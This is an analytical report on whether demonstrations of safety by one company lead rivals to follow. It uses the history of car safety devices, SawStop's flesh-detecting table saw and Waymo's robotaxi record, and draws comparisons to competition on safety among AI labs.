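Volvo gained a lasting reputation for safety. Fortune (2024) still describes safety as the company's distinctive selling point, especially to young families. This suggests that Volvo has earned a safety premium that rivals haven't competed away in 65 years, though it doesn't show how large that premium has been.

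Side airbags, a later Volvo innovation, fit the argument better. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, a history from about 1995, credits Volvo with the first separate airbags for side impacts, in its 1995 models. Kahane estimates that 33% of new American cars had side airbags of some kind by 2003. In December 2003, carmakers jointly committed to better side-impact protection, and by 2009 the share was 97%. Volvo's example may explain the rise to 33%, but the rest of the increase came after the carmakers' agreement and with a federal rule on the way.

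### General Motors' unsold airbags

GM took a bigger risk on safety than any other carmaker. Its president, Edward Cole, believed in airbags, and the company offered them on large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs in model years 1974 to 1976, for $181 to $300. According to Invention & Technology, GM installed tooling for 100,000 airbag cars a year but built 10,321 in three years, or about 3% of capacity.

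The reasons are disputed. The Wall Street Journal accused GM and its dealers of discouraging sales, an accusation Invention & Technology finds bizarre given how much GM had invested. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983) draws on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. It stresses that sellers first had to calm buyers' fears and doubts, because otherwise people could dismiss airbags as poor value. Some doubt was reasonable, since GM's own investigators found that the bags reduced serious injuries to drivers by 8% to 21% in frontal collisions, but that passengers suffered about a third more of the less severe injuries.

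GM was also testing the market for equipment it expected regulation to require anyway. Since 1969 the government had been planning to mandate passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. MotorBiscuit quotes a New York Times report from August 1974 that the rule as then written would apply to 1976 models. Officials kept postponing the rule.

Rivals can learn from failed demonstrations too. After GM's airbag demonstration failed, American buyers could not get a new car with airbags for about eight years. Eaton, a supplier that had worked on airbags since 1964, gave up in 1978, citing a limited market and the threat of liability suits. Antitrust law had also kept the carmakers from sharing the development work, so Ford and GM duplicated much of it.

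GM again promised airbags, for its large 1982 cars, and then cancelled them, as Nader complained in *Is GM Full of Hot Air?*. At about the same time, Nader predicted that other carmakers would follow GM but ignore Mercedes-Benz, which also planned to fit airbags but sold only about 50,000 cars a year in the United States. Amodei makes the same point about leading AI labs.

### Chrysler and the second launch

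Mercedes brought airbags back in 1984, and Ford offered them on two 1986 models for $815, but Kahane estimates that only about 0.5% of new cars had airbags in 1986.

By then the government had settled its passive-restraint rule, which required carmakers to phase in such restraints from model year 1987. By 1990 every new car needed either a driver's airbag or automatic seat belts, which wrapped around the occupant when the door closed or ran along a motorised track. Chrysler chose to make driver's airbags standard in all the cars it built. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had lobbied President Nixon against passive restraints in the early 1970s, but now promoted airbags in television commercials.

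Chrysler's competitors were unprepared. Many had chosen automatic belts, which buyers found annoying, and they hurried to replace them with airbags. The share of new cars with airbags rose from 3% in 1989 to 26% in 1990, 51% in 1992 and 99.5% in 1995, while automatic belts peaked at 41% in 1991 and then disappeared. Congress voted to require airbags in late 1991, with a phase-in from 1996. Roughly half of the increase came before the vote, and nearly all of it before the requirement took effect.

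Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, find that carmakers offered airbags because consumers were willing to pay for them, and that this willingness grew as the media and friends passed on reports of real crashes. In one such crash, in Virginia in March 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons collided head-on at a combined speed of 70 miles an hour. Both drivers walked away with minor injuries and later appeared in a public-safety film. Mannering and Winston conclude that the market generally worked efficiently, and they question the value of safety regulation.

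This finding better explains why airbags beat automatic belts than why carmakers offered either. The 1984 rule barred carmakers from selling new cars with only ordinary belts, the cheapest option. Buyers could not show a growing preference for airbags while no carmaker sold them. Passenger airbags spread much later than driver airbags. Fewer than 1% of new cars had one in 1991, but the new law required them too, and by 1997 every new car had one.

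Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and antilock brakes, but that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips, much as the labs in Gan's model speed up when safety research becomes more productive. However, *Invention & Technology* cites an insurance-industry estimate that driver deaths in frontal crashes were about 24% lower in cars with airbags and belts than in cars with belts alone.

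### Stability control after the A-Class rollover

Electronic stability control detects when a car is starting to skid and steadies it. Mercedes and its supplier Bosch introduced the system in 1995 on an expensive coupé. Two years later Mercedes launched the A-Class, its first compact car, without it.

On 21 October 1997 a tester from a Swedish magazine rolled a Mercedes A-Class in the "moose test", a sudden swerve like one made to avoid an animal. Diermeier and Marechal (2003) describe how the press coverage threatened the launch. Mercedes made free upgrades to the 18,000 cars it had already delivered, according to The Brake Report. Mercedes-Benz says it then made stability control standard on the A-Class from February 1998 and extended it to its other models from 1999. CarSifu's *Cars are safer today, thanks to Mercedes-Benz's infamous elk test* puts the cost at 100 million marks a year.

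The demonstration that mattered was thus a failure in a test run by an outsider. CarSifu reports that German carmakers then used stability control as a selling point and that others followed. Copying was fairly easy because carmakers could buy the system from a supplier. Bosch had already expanded production for the A-Class, setting up a second sensor line in less than three months, according to autotrade.ie's *25 years of ESP*.

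In Europe, 47% of new cars had electronic stability control by the first half of 2007, according to RoadSafe's *Choose ESC*. The law did not require it on new models until November 2011, or on all new cars until 2014. So about half of the market had adopted it voluntarily within ten years. The share ranged from 41% in Italy to 93% in Sweden, where public agencies, insurers and carmakers had been promoting it together since 2003.

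Stability control spread more slowly in the United States. Kahane estimates that 20% of new cars had it in model year 2007, when NHTSA issued a rule phasing it in over the 2009 to 2012 models. NHTSA (2007) gives a somewhat higher figure, 29% in 2006, for all light vehicles, including pickups and sport utility vehicles. It also reports that carmakers already planned to reach 71% by 2011 without the rule. These plans are good evidence that adoption would have risen much further without regulation, although carmakers submitted them in the summer of 2006 and may have expected the rule.

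Voluntary adoption left gaps. Bosch's *ESP®* says that 82% of new cars worldwide have stability control. Global NCAP, which campaigns for safer cars, noted that China, the largest producer, had no rule requiring it.

### Crash ratings

Since 1979 NHTSA has crashed new cars into barriers and published the results for buyers. The law doesn't require carmakers to score well, but Kahane estimates that the share of new cars with design improvements linked to these frontal tests rose from zero in 1981 to 48% in 1983 and 97% in 1986. These improvements spread faster than any of the devices in this section did without a mandate.

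Ratings help buyers recognise safety, and in the two-lab model buyers' ability to do so can determine whether both firms choose Safe or Fast. In 1956 buyers could not tell a sound seat belt from one whose stitching would tear, but in the 1980s they could compare test results. Carmakers then competed on safety, though this competition relied on a public agency to choose the test, pay for it and publish the scores. Global NCAP's secretary general credits both regulation and consumer information for the fall in deaths in *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

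However, a rating leads carmakers to improve only what it measures. A frontal crash test gives them no reason to strengthen the doors or protect pedestrians.

The table sets Kahane's estimates beside the dates of the American rules.

| Safety measure | Demonstration | Federal requirement | Share of new US cars before it | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front lap belts | Ford, 1956 models | January 1968 | 99% (1967), with some state laws already in force | Three-point belts replaced them |
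| Front three-point belts | Volvo, 1959 | Shoulder belts from 1968, one-piece belts for 1974 models | 0.65% (1967), 26% (1973) | 100% (1974) |
| Airbags | GM, 1974 to 1976; Chrysler, about 1990 | Airbags or automatic belts from 1987 models; airbags from 1996 | 0.5% (1986), 99.5% (1995) | 100% (1997) |
| Stability control | Mercedes, 1997 to 1998 | Phased in over 2009 to 2012 models | 30% (2008) | 100% (2012) |
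| Improvements linked to frontal crash ratings | Published tests from 1979 | None | 97% (1986) | Not applicable |

### The "Volvo moment" argument for AI

Arbel, a law professor, credits Volvo with foresight. Competitors thought safety didn't sell, but Volvo saw that customers cared about it, shared its seat belt design with everyone and became one of the best-known car brands in the world. Arbel wants American AI labs to make a similar bet.

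Arbel doesn't expect them to do so on their own. The essay proposes "catalytic regulation", which uses public rewards to steer competition toward safety. One proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the credit that drew drug companies into developing treatments for rare diseases. Another is a tax reduction, perhaps 10% per token (the unit of text by which labs charge), for customers who use AI systems with a safety certificate. Labs with a good safety record would also get priority in federal purchasing, and a few would receive a presidential medal.

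Arbel gives two main reasons for public money. The first is that a lab that shares a safety technique bears the cost while its competitors use it for free. The second is that labs neglect safety even when they can afford it. Arbel's example is OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave the team 1% to 2%. Both reasons count against the idea that a safe and profitable product would be enough by itself.

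The history of the belt supports these doubts more than it supports the "Volvo moment". Arbel points out that Volvo acted nine years before federal law required belts and decades before three-point belts became the norm. In new American cars, the delay was about 15 years. Volvo let rivals copy the design for free, but the American carmakers waited until they had to adopt it. Volvo's main contribution was a tested design that regulators could later require. Arbel hopes for something similar in AI, where voluntary practices might become the standard of "reasonable care" in negligence cases or the basis for later mandates.

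Airbags and crash ratings are better precedents for catalytic regulation, because public action led companies to compete on safety. But that competition depended on tests that buyers could trust. Arbel concedes that many AI safety benchmarks track general capability, so a lab can present a more capable model as a safer one. Arbel also acknowledges that "we do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI," and AI has no equivalent of NHTSA's crash tests either.

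The main weakness of the comparison is that a seat belt protects the person who pays for it and their family in the car. A belt also doesn't make the car slower or delay its launch, so d in the two-lab model was close to zero, and Ford charged $9 extra for belts in 1956. These are about the easiest conditions for a safety premium, and most buyers still declined to pay it. A driverless car is a harder case because it can also injure people in the street. A chatbot's safeguard against helping to make a pathogen is harder still, because it protects mostly strangers and the customer may notice it only when the chatbot refuses a harmless question.

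## The table saw that stops when it touches skin

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. A safer saw mainly protects its user, so buyers have as direct a reason to pay for one as for a seat belt. Since 2004, the Oregon company SawStop has sold saws with a blade that stops when it touches skin. Most table saws sold in the United States still have no such feature.

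### How the saw works

The saw runs a small electrical signal through its blade. Wood hardly affects the signal, but a human body absorbs part of it. When the signal drops, a spring drives a block of aluminium into the teeth, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. The whole sequence takes less than five milliseconds, according to *Revised Final Table Saws Market Research Report* (Israel, Baumann and Baxter, 2016), a study for American regulators.

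Stephen Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, invented the system in 1999. He demonstrated it by pushing a hot dog into the running blade, which stopped after barely marking it. In 2000 he numbed one of his fingers and repeated the test with it. The finger hurt and bled a lot, but the blade didn't sever it. He showed a prototype at a trade fair that August.

This safety claim is unusually easy for an outsider to check. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency that regulates consumer goods, later moved an artificial finger into a SawStop blade at one metre per second, and the cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep. According to the CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), cuts shallower than 3.5 millimetres don't damage nerves or arteries. SawStop also gave the agency data on more than 7,000 activations,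 none of which ended in a severe injury.

The CPSC estimates that table-saw blades caused 49,176 injuries needing medical treatment in 2017, at a cost to society of $3.97 billion. Amputations made up about 9% of the injuries and 55% of the cost. Pain and suffering, which the agency valued from jury awards, account for 69% of the cost. The Power Tool Institute, a trade group whose members sell about 80% of American table saws, disputes the estimate. Its *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* cites an outside review that puts the cost at least 50% lower.

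### Why the toolmakers declined

Gass had not planned to make saws himself, and from 2000 he offered licences to the large toolmakers. Ryobi came closest to accepting. According to Hackaday (2017), the terms in 2002 were 3% of the wholesale price of each saw with the device, rising to 8% if the industry adopted it. But the Power Tool Institute says SawStop demanded 8% of the retail value, and Israel and colleagues heard from manufacturers that Gass had wanted 10%. Ryobi kept stalling, and no large toolmaker ever took a licence.

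The royalty can't have been the main expense for cheap saws. The institute puts the median price of a bench saw, the small portable kind, at about $250, so even a 10% royalty would come to about $25. SawStop estimated the extra parts at $58 a saw, and Black & Decker at $74. Manufacturers would also have to redesign every model, partly because the frame has to absorb the shock of the brake.

WESA's *Table Saw Technology Aims to Save Fingers* (2004) reports that toolmakers also argued the device was unproven and might not withstand heavy use. Wet wood can set off the brake by mistake, and each activation ruins the blade and a brake cartridge, which together cost $125 to $185 to replace. The two sides still disagree about most of the numbers, as figures from the CPSC, Israel and colleagues, and the Power Tool Institute show.

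| | SawStop's figure | Power Tool Institute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign and tooling | $200,000 for its first large saw, $700,000 for its first bench saw | $2 million to $10 million per manufacturer |
| Added price of a bench saw | Less than $150 | $900 to $1,000 |
| How often the brake fires | About once in nine years of use | More than once a year |

Both sides base the last figure on sales of replacement cartridges, so at least one must be badly wrong. The CPSC expected prices to rise by $285 to $700, well above SawStop's figure and below the institute's.

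The institute also argues that SawStop owners touch the blade nearly five times as often as other users, because they feel safe and leave off the blade guard. Some drivers may have responded to airbags in a similar way. The CPSC replied that it could not predict whether users would become careless, but that if they did, an effective brake would still make their injuries less severe.

### The fear of admitting fault

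In 2001 Gass demonstrated his saw to lawyers who defend manufacturers in injury cases. Hackaday reports that the next speaker, a lawyer for Black & Decker, presented a hypothetical lawsuit involving SawStop. Gass understood the main point to be that if the industry adopted the brake, a court could treat any saw without it as defective.

This fear gives companies a reason to avoid a successful demonstration. A toolmaker that puts the brake on one model shows that the brake is practical. Anyone injured by one of its older or cheaper saws can then ask why that saw didn't have one. While no large manufacturer uses the brake, each can tell a jury that the technology is experimental. The first to adopt it would weaken that defence for every manufacturer, including itself.

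Saw makers that didn't adopt the technology weren't fully protected from liability. Carlos Osorio, who seriously injured his fingers on a Ryobi saw, sued its maker in 2006 for leaving out flesh detection. McKenna (2010) reports that he won $1.5 million. Gass testified that Ryobi could have licensed the technology in 2000.

Damages like these make it more expensive to sell the unsafe product, but one award is much less than the cost of changing a whole product line. The CPSC's lowest estimate of the added manufacturing cost is $193 per bench saw, and its figures imply that Americans buy about 517,000 bench saws a year. Adding the brake to all of them would cost about $100 million a year, as much as 67 awards of Osorio's size. Fewer cases might be enough to change the toolmakers' minds, since customers would bear part of that cost and lawsuits are expensive to defend, but it would still take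 many.

### SawStop starts making saws

Gass had no licensee, so he hired a Taiwanese factory. Fine Homebuilding's *SawStop Revisited* (2003) gives planned prices of $699 for a mid-sized contractor saw and $2,199 for a heavier cabinet saw. By 2015 SawStop had told Israel and colleagues that it led the American market for cast-iron table saws, which they took to mean contractor and cabinet saws. TTS Tooltechnic Systems, the German group that owns the toolmaker Festool, bought SawStop in 2017.

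This was a success in a small part of the market. The CPSC's figures imply annual sales of about 134,000 contractor and cabinet saws, out of 651,000 table saws. Even if SawStop had sold every contractor and cabinet saw, it would have reached only about one table-saw buyer in five. It didn't offer a bench saw until 2015, and its cheapest model in 2023 cost $900, while other companies' bench saws started at under $150.

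Once SawStop sold its own saws, it had a reason to refuse licences. ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* quotes a filing in which Stanley Black & Decker alleges that Stanley, Bosch and Ryobi each asked for a licence in 2009. SawStop allegedly refused because it feared losing sales. The filing comes from a competitor, but Gass gave Israel and colleagues a similar reason. He said he would accept a royalty of 8% of the wholesale price only if a law required the technology, because otherwise rivals would undercut his saws and force him out of business.

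### The patents and Bosch's rival saw

Bosch, which had supplied Mercedes with stability control, announced its own safety saw, the REAXX, in 2015 at $1,499. When the REAXX detects skin, a gas cartridge throws the blade below the table without stopping it, so the blade survives. In the CPSC's tests it made cuts 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres deep, about the same as SawStop's. According to Fine Homebuilding's *Bosch Responds to SawStop Lawsuit* (2016), Bosch said it had used technology developed with the Power Tool Institute. SawStop's demonstration had probably encouraged its rivals to do research, even though they were not selling the result.

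SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission (USITC), which can block imports that infringe American patents. A commission judge found that the REAXX infringed two of the four patents in dispute, according to USITC (2017), and in January 2017 the commission banned its import. Woodworking Network reported that the ban took effect that March and also covered replacement cartridges.

SawStop has continued to enforce its patents. In May 2024 it sued Felder, an Austrian company whose saw senses an approaching hand and drops the blade before they touch. Woodshop News' *Felder Brings K 700 PCS Sliding Table Saw to U.S. Market* gives a starting price of $14,998 for an American model with this system.

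Most of the industry adopted a better blade guard instead. Toolmakers began selling saws with a modular guard in 2007, and an industry standard has called for one since 2010. The institute says its members had introduced more than 7 million such saws by 2021. A CPSC study of injuries in 2017 found that saws that didn't meet the standard carried about seven times the risk of those that did, but the agency distrusts that result. Its estimate of emergency-room injuries was about 30,000 in both 2010 and 2021, and many users take the guard off. The guard was cheap and involved no dispute with SawStop, so it spread much more widely than the brake.

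### Two decades of rulemaking

Gass and his colleagues asked the CPSC for a mandatory rule in April 2003, before they had sold a saw. The agency voted to proceed in July 2006 and lost its quorum four days later. It published a first notice in 2011, a proposed rule in 2017 and a revised proposal in November 2023. The 2023 version would have required every new table saw to cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe moving at one metre per second. Manufacturers could have used any technology that passed the test, and would have had three years to prepare.

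The CPSC estimated that the rule would bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It also expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17% to 50%.

Gass helped make the case for a rule that would benefit his company. Fine Woodworking's *SawStop inventor Steve Gass defends the latest table saw verdicts* (2011) notes that both the CPSC and the court in Osorio's case relied heavily on his testimony and data. The one commissioner who voted against the 2023 proposal warned in a CPSC statement that the agency risked creating a monopoly, because it didn't know whether SawStop would license its patents or on what terms.

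In February 2024 SawStop offered to open one patent to the public, but only once a rule took effect. CPSC commissioners Feldman and Dziak pointed out in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention to Act as a "Gatekeeper"* that the company owned more than 100. SawStop's chief executive had told the commission "We are not a gatekeeper", but would not commit to licensing the other patents. The commissioners thought the lawsuit against Felder three months later showed the company's true intentions.

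The CPSC abandoned the rule in August 2025 under new leadership. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) listed the rule among proposals the agency no longer intended to finish. The CPSC formally withdrew it on 29 September, and any further action would need a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025). Toolmakers can therefore still sell saws without the brake in 2026. Bills in California and Illinois had also stalled, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*. Within the industry, ballots to add a similar requirement to the voluntary standard failed in 2015 and 2016.

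### Market failure or patent barrier

Salon (2013) describes an industry resisting a major safety advance that might have been bad for business, but also calls the inventor "armed to the teeth with patents". The industry's resistance and the inventor's patents suggest different explanations of why the brake didn't spread.

The case for market failure rests on how much harm the brake could prevent. The CPSC estimates that injuries cost an average of $411 a year for each bench saw in use, more than a typical bench saw costs to buy. Over the life of the saw, the brake would prevent about $3,150 of harm at a cost of $338 to $1,210. Most of that harm falls on users, yet many people who commented on the rule said they accepted the risk and wanted to choose for themselves. Some may underestimate the danger. But owners also differ widely, and someone who uses a saw twice a year may be sensible to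 buy a cheaper saw without the brake.

The case against SawStop rests on its refusals and its lawsuits. Bosch had a working alternative that left the blade intact, and SawStop's patents kept it off the American market. Grizzly, a smaller toolmaker, says it sought a licence in 2000 and 2007 but could not accept SawStop's demand that it convert every model it sold.

Each explanation seems right about a different period. In the early 2000s SawStop offered licences and the large toolmakers turned them down. By 2009, if Stanley's account is right, SawStop was refusing the toolmakers' requests for licences. The toolmakers' earlier refusals helped cause this, because they led an inventor who wanted royalties to become a manufacturer with sales to protect.

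Open patents alone would probably not have brought the brake to cheap saws. Volvo let everyone use its seat belt, but American carmakers didn't adopt it until the law changed. Bosch used its own technology, but planned to charge $200 more than SawStop did for its first bench saw. Gass predicted that bench saws with the brake could sell for about $299, and perhaps $199 after ten years, but he assumed a mandate and high-volume production.

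SawStop's patents have been expiring since 2021, which should eventually show how much they mattered. The alternatives so far are expensive. Woodshop News' *Waiting for the future* puts the systems from the European makers Felder and Altendorf at over $20,000, and gives an expected price of $8,000 to $12,000 for a forthcoming saw from Harvey. The Power Tool Institute says some broad patents last into the 2030s, so it is too early to conclude that patents were unimportant.

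### Safe saws for some buyers

SawStop could prosper without changing its rivals because table-saw buyers differ so much. A cabinetmaker spending $3,000 on a saw can afford a few hundred dollars more for a brake, but the same brake could double the price of a $250 saw. In the two-lab model, both labs make the same choice because they face the same condition, m > t + d. In the saw market, the safety premium was large enough to meet that condition at the top of the market but not at the bottom, so safe and unsafe saws both remained profitable.

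SawStop's success may even have reduced the pressure on other toolmakers to make safer saws. It attracted many of the buyers who cared most about safety, so its rivals were left with customers who were less willing to pay for a brake and could reasonably conclude that those customers wanted cheap saws.

A SawStop protects its user whatever saw the neighbours buy, so it does some good even if only part of the market adopts it. A careful AI lab could not protect its customers in the same way from a catastrophe caused by a rival's model.

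## Waymo and its robotaxi rivals

Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, are the nearest existing test of whether a safe and successful AI product changes what rivals do, because people already pay to use them and researchers can count their crashes. The American leader is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### A popular and expensive service

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By October 2026 it had more than 4,000 driverless cars in 15 American markets and was selling over 500,000 rides a week, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026).

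Investors have rewarded this growth. Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet's Waymo Nearly Triples Valuation In 2 Years With $16B Raise* reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, up from $45 billion in October 2024. Waymo promoted a safety record "statistically superior to human driving" when it announced the deal. But rides had also more than tripled in a year, so it is hard to tell how much of the valuation is due to safety.

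Waymo's valuation doesn't show that it is profitable either, and its approach is expensive. Its cars cost two to three times as much as Tesla's. Hubbard (2026) notes in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that they drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger.

### The comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table compares its crashes, whoever caused them, with those of average human drivers on similar streets.

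| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These rates mean that Waymo had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. The improvement is greatest at junctions, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles instead of 404. It is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169, probably because Waymo can do little about drivers who hit its cars from behind.

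The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The researchers start with police records for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is a crash for both. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since crash rates vary a lot within a city. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because a federal study estimates that people don't report 32% of them to the police.

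That last correction matters, but the result doesn't depend on it. Without it, Waymo would have about 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, found a similar figure for injuries. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examines about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer of these crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

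Waymo also compares well on insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that an insurers' association still wants better data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses.

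### Why deaths are harder to compare

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough to make one. If human drivers on the same streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over 271 million miles, but about 7% of the time they would have none by chance. Even a perfect record would therefore narrowly miss the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance. If Waymo halved the rate of fatal crashes, it would need roughly 1.2 billion miles to show it.

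*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor crashes are common enough to compare after a few million miles, but comparing severe crashes requires far more miles, especially if the difference in crash rates is small.

Waymo has tried to fill this gap with simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is encouraging, but simulations of past human crashes can't include mistakes that only a robotaxi would make.

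### Objections to the record

Robotaxi crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty robotaxi. In the crashes it compared, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers, and empty cars explain about 42% of this gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that deploy an airbag have fallen as much as injuries have. This is a good answer, although it doesn't show exactly how large the safety benefit is after accounting for empty cars.

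Another objection is that the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, whereas a robotaxi passenger might otherwise take an Uber. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of MIT as saying that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was safer than an equivalent trip with a human driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo's early driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, only slightly fewer than the Uber drivers' 15.5. However, this count includes minor crashes and covers only about a million Waymo miles.

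The companies also write their own crash reports. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts and checked its answers against the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact points indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them from the companies' descriptions.

### Recalls and the freeway ban

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that hurts no one, and Waymo's cars have done a good deal of it. In September 2025 a television station showed one driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The Austin school district documented 19 similar violations, including one just after a student had crossed in front of the car, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo issued a software recall that December.

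The fix may not have worked. In November 2026 the road-safety agency NHTSA opened an inquiry into it because most of the violations came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, as The Straits Times reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran into the street near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo drove into floodwater on a fast road in April, which led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles.

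Waymo's most serious setback came on freeways, where it had started carrying passengers in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its freeway service, recalled all 3,871 cars in its fleet and resumed in July with new software. On 5 November, three cars entered another closed section, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

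California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo proves it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway service in other states. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over officers directing traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

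None of this refutes the injury figures, which cover city streets. But hundreds of millions of safe miles there did not show that the cars were ready for freeways.

### Cruise's crash and closure

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco in 2023. Chen and Shladover's figures imply that Cruise's driverless cars had 44 crashes in about 727,000 miles, while Waymo's had 14 in about 995,000. Cruise's rate was more than four times as high. Waymo's better record had not forced Cruise to match it by August 2023, when California allowed both companies to sell rides throughout the city at any hour.

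On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Then, while trying to pull over, it dragged her about 20 feet, as *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* also notes. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators.

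General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand and an increasingly competitive market. Waymo's success probably helped push Cruise out of the robotaxi market, but Cruise was already struggling and had been without its California driverless permits for more than a year.

### What Tesla copied

Tesla had more to copy from Waymo than any other rival did. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers, so that one type of sensor can make up for another's weaknesses. Tesla uses only cameras and hasn't added the other sensors despite Waymo's record. Boshouwers explains in *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, considered them too expensive and unnecessary.

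Tesla's testing has come to look more like Waymo's. Tesla launched a small service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor the driving. At the time, Musk called the technology "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's expansion city by city. A year later, Tesla's executives were explaining the difficulties of individual cities, and customers had travelled only 380,000 of their 2.5 million robotaxi miles without a monitor in the car, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).

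Technical problems are enough to explain this caution without Waymo's example. In October 2026, Tesla's head of AI software said the main obstacles to expansion were still technical, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). A company whose cars aren't ready has reason to keep monitors in them whatever its competitors do.

Tesla's safety disclosures offer better evidence of a demonstration effect. In autumn 2025 Waymo's co-CEO, Tekedra Mawakana, publicly called on other companies to release more safety data. A few weeks later Tesla published its most detailed figures so far, including an estimate of about 5 million miles between major collisions (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). The News Wheel's *Tesla Responds to Waymo's Calls for Transparency With New Safety Report*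 describes this as an apparent response to Waymo.

Even if it was, Tesla copied the less important part, because its figures cover private cars whose owners supervise the driving, while Mawakana's strongest criticism was about fleets with nobody at the wheel. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) also complains of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's data.

Tesla was more secretive about its robotaxis. According to Electrek, it was the only operator to black out the descriptions in all of its federal crash reports for most of a year, before it released all 17 in May 2026. By July it had filed 22 reports, and a remote employee had been driving the car in three of the crashes (Electrek, 2026). Remote staff at other companies usually advise the software and don't drive, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

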